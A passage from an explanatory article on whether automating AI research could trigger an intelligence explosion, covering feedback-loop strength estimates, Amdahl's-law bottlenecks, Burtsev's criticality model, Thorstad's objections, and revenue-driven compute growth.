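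On these figures, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.6. The fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only staff work, while research also depends on chips. But 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If AI had added nothing over the first eight points, a fourfold gain over the last eight would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold.

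The threshold would also fall, to about 7%, if algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold. But tenfold growth is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, it should raise the capability index by about 25 points a year, but the index has been rising by 14.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a second way to estimate the gain per point. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by a factor for how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3, so for the gain per point to reach 0.15, running AI would have to account for at least half of research spending. Companies don't publish that share, and it is probably still low, but it may be rising very quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of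 its research compute used for internal coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The available figures suggest that the loop is currently too weak to sustain itself, but not by enough to be reassuring about the next few years.

### Why a growth spurt can stall

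Even if the product rises above 1, Amdahl's law can bring it back down. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement can cut it below 50.

The loop weakens as the second process improves. At first, a 1% improvement in that process reduces the total by about 0.5%. After the first tenfold improvement, another 1% reduces the total by only about 0.09%. Progress then stalls unless AI learns to improve the first process too.

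Cunningham and colleagues expect these spurts because AI will help more with some parts of model development than others. It may help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster. Testing new architectures takes far more. For the same reason, AI might improve rapidly at coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms but more slowly at messier work. The software loop could then accelerate with little effect on most of the economy.

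*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also lists hard-to-automate tasks among the possible bottlenecks. But the paper notes that AI may differ from earlier technologies that helped improve themselves, because AI can take over a growing share of the research, so each advance would speed up more of the process. Whether a spurt stalls depends on whether AI takes over the remaining tasks before they become the main source of delay.

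### How long does each round take?

A strong loop can still be slow if improvements take a long time to reach the next system. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models strength and delay separately. His measure of strength resembles k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor:

R = χa/σ

Here a is the increase in research productivity from a small gain in capability, χ is the share of that increase that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. Hiring more researchers speeds up progress but, in the simplest version of the model, doesn't change R.

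The delay doesn't change the threshold, but it limits how quickly gains can grow. However fast the research goes, a small gain can grow by a factor of at most R per cycle. With R = 1.5, a gain takes at least 1.7 cycles to double. That minimum is about ten months if a cycle takes six months, as it might for a new architecture, and less than two days if a cycle takes one day, as it might for a new scaffold.

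This also affects the table of doubling times. With r = 2, the fourth doubling takes only 2.1 months, which is less than a three-month training run. Later doublings would therefore take longer than the formula predicts, unless training runs also got shorter. Forethought suggests they could, since better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient. But if a model needs half as much compute, developers can use that saving either to train it in half the time or to train a better one in the original time.

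Burtsev simulated feedback of different strengths with a six-month delay. In his model, progress gets harder as capability approaches a ceiling. He placed human-level general AI halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence 80% of the way.

| Feedback | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| Weak (R always below 1) | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| Moderate (R briefly above 1) | 12.9 | 11.8 |
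| Very strong | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev had no direct measurements of the feedback's strength, so he chose values to show different patterns, not to make forecasts. In his model, weak feedback brought superintelligence 22 years closer without ever becoming self-sustaining, so faster progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. Even with very strong feedback, R eventually fell below 1 because progress became so hard near the ceiling. A new kind of architecture could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

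Sharing improvements between companies can also strengthen the loop. Suppose each unit of improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.7 units there in the next cycle and 0.4 units at the other. Without sharing, each company's gains would shrink every cycle. With sharing, if both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle, and the gains keep growing.

### Are the growth assumptions plausible?

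Philosophers have debated whether to expect sustained acceleration. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that an intelligence explosion would require such extraordinary growth that its supporters need to give much stronger evidence than they have. Accelerating trends often flatten out. For example, a 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion.

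Thorstad's central objection is that good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Productivity in chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He also argues that one process that resists improvement can hold back all the others, and that energy, materials and factories take time to expand. Like Felten, he argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, in chess as well as in Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

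He finds the opposing arguments weak. Chalmers argues that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Even if the comparison is right, it covers only one moment at the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumed that capability had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but the effort behind Moore's law had grown enormously.

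Diminishing returns don't settle the question, however. In Thorstad's own chip example, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity fell 18-fold over that period, so the industry had to increase its research effort about 18-fold, or just over four doublings, to keep pace. That puts r at about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Bostrom's assumptions imply an ε of 2, and correcting them for the growth in effort lowers it only to about 1.8. The example shows that ideas can become much harder to find while r stays above 1. It doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because AI software may have much lower returns than chips.

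The argument from linear performance is also weaker than it looks, because whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings in chess. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure that grows exponentially. One candidate is METR's time horizon, which measures AI systems by how long people need for the tasks the systems can complete. Ho suggests that the time horizon grows roughly exponentially when training compute does. But a machine that can do tasks taking people twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent, and the software loop depends on how much research the machine can do.

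*Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis from a weaker one. It argues that the weak version has better support and faces less serious objections, but is nearly as worrying for safety. This seems the most convincing response, since very fast progress could matter a great deal even if it ended well short of an explosion. Thorstad (2024) called the growth assumptions "undersupported" instead of "implausible" when he published his paper in *Philosophical Studies*. The milder claim is easier to defend, because nobody has yet measured r or the compute bottleneck well enough to justify confidence in a long acceleration.

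### Revenue that buys more chips

Companies can also add hardware. A more capable AI system attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. Developers can then link those chips to train a larger successor, or use them to run more agents and experiments. Experiments are especially easy to spread across extra chips, because many can run at the same time without exchanging data. Extra chips therefore raise the maximum speed of research and let developers use methods that work only at large scale.

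The software loop and the growth of computer networks reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of the software loop to that of the loops in which revenue pays for compute and data. The system accelerates if the total is above 1, even if no loop is strong enough to accelerate it alone.

Nobody has measured all these loops, but a rough calculation shows how much they could matter. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the capability index has risen by 14 points a year. If better models caused all the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 8%. Multiplying 0.08 by 6.5, the response of capability to training compute, gives about 0.5 for this loop. Adding 0.6 for the software loop brings the total to slightly above 1. The true total is probably lower, because revenue also grows when more customers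 discover existing models, and the 0.6 is probably too high.

Revenue takes much longer than a software change to have an effect. Companies must order chips and build data centres, and large sites may wait years for a grid connection. If several AI companies expand at once, they may also drive up the price of chips. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. AI companies also still get much of their money from investors, so if investors' expectations fell, companies could buy chips more slowly even while their models kept improving.
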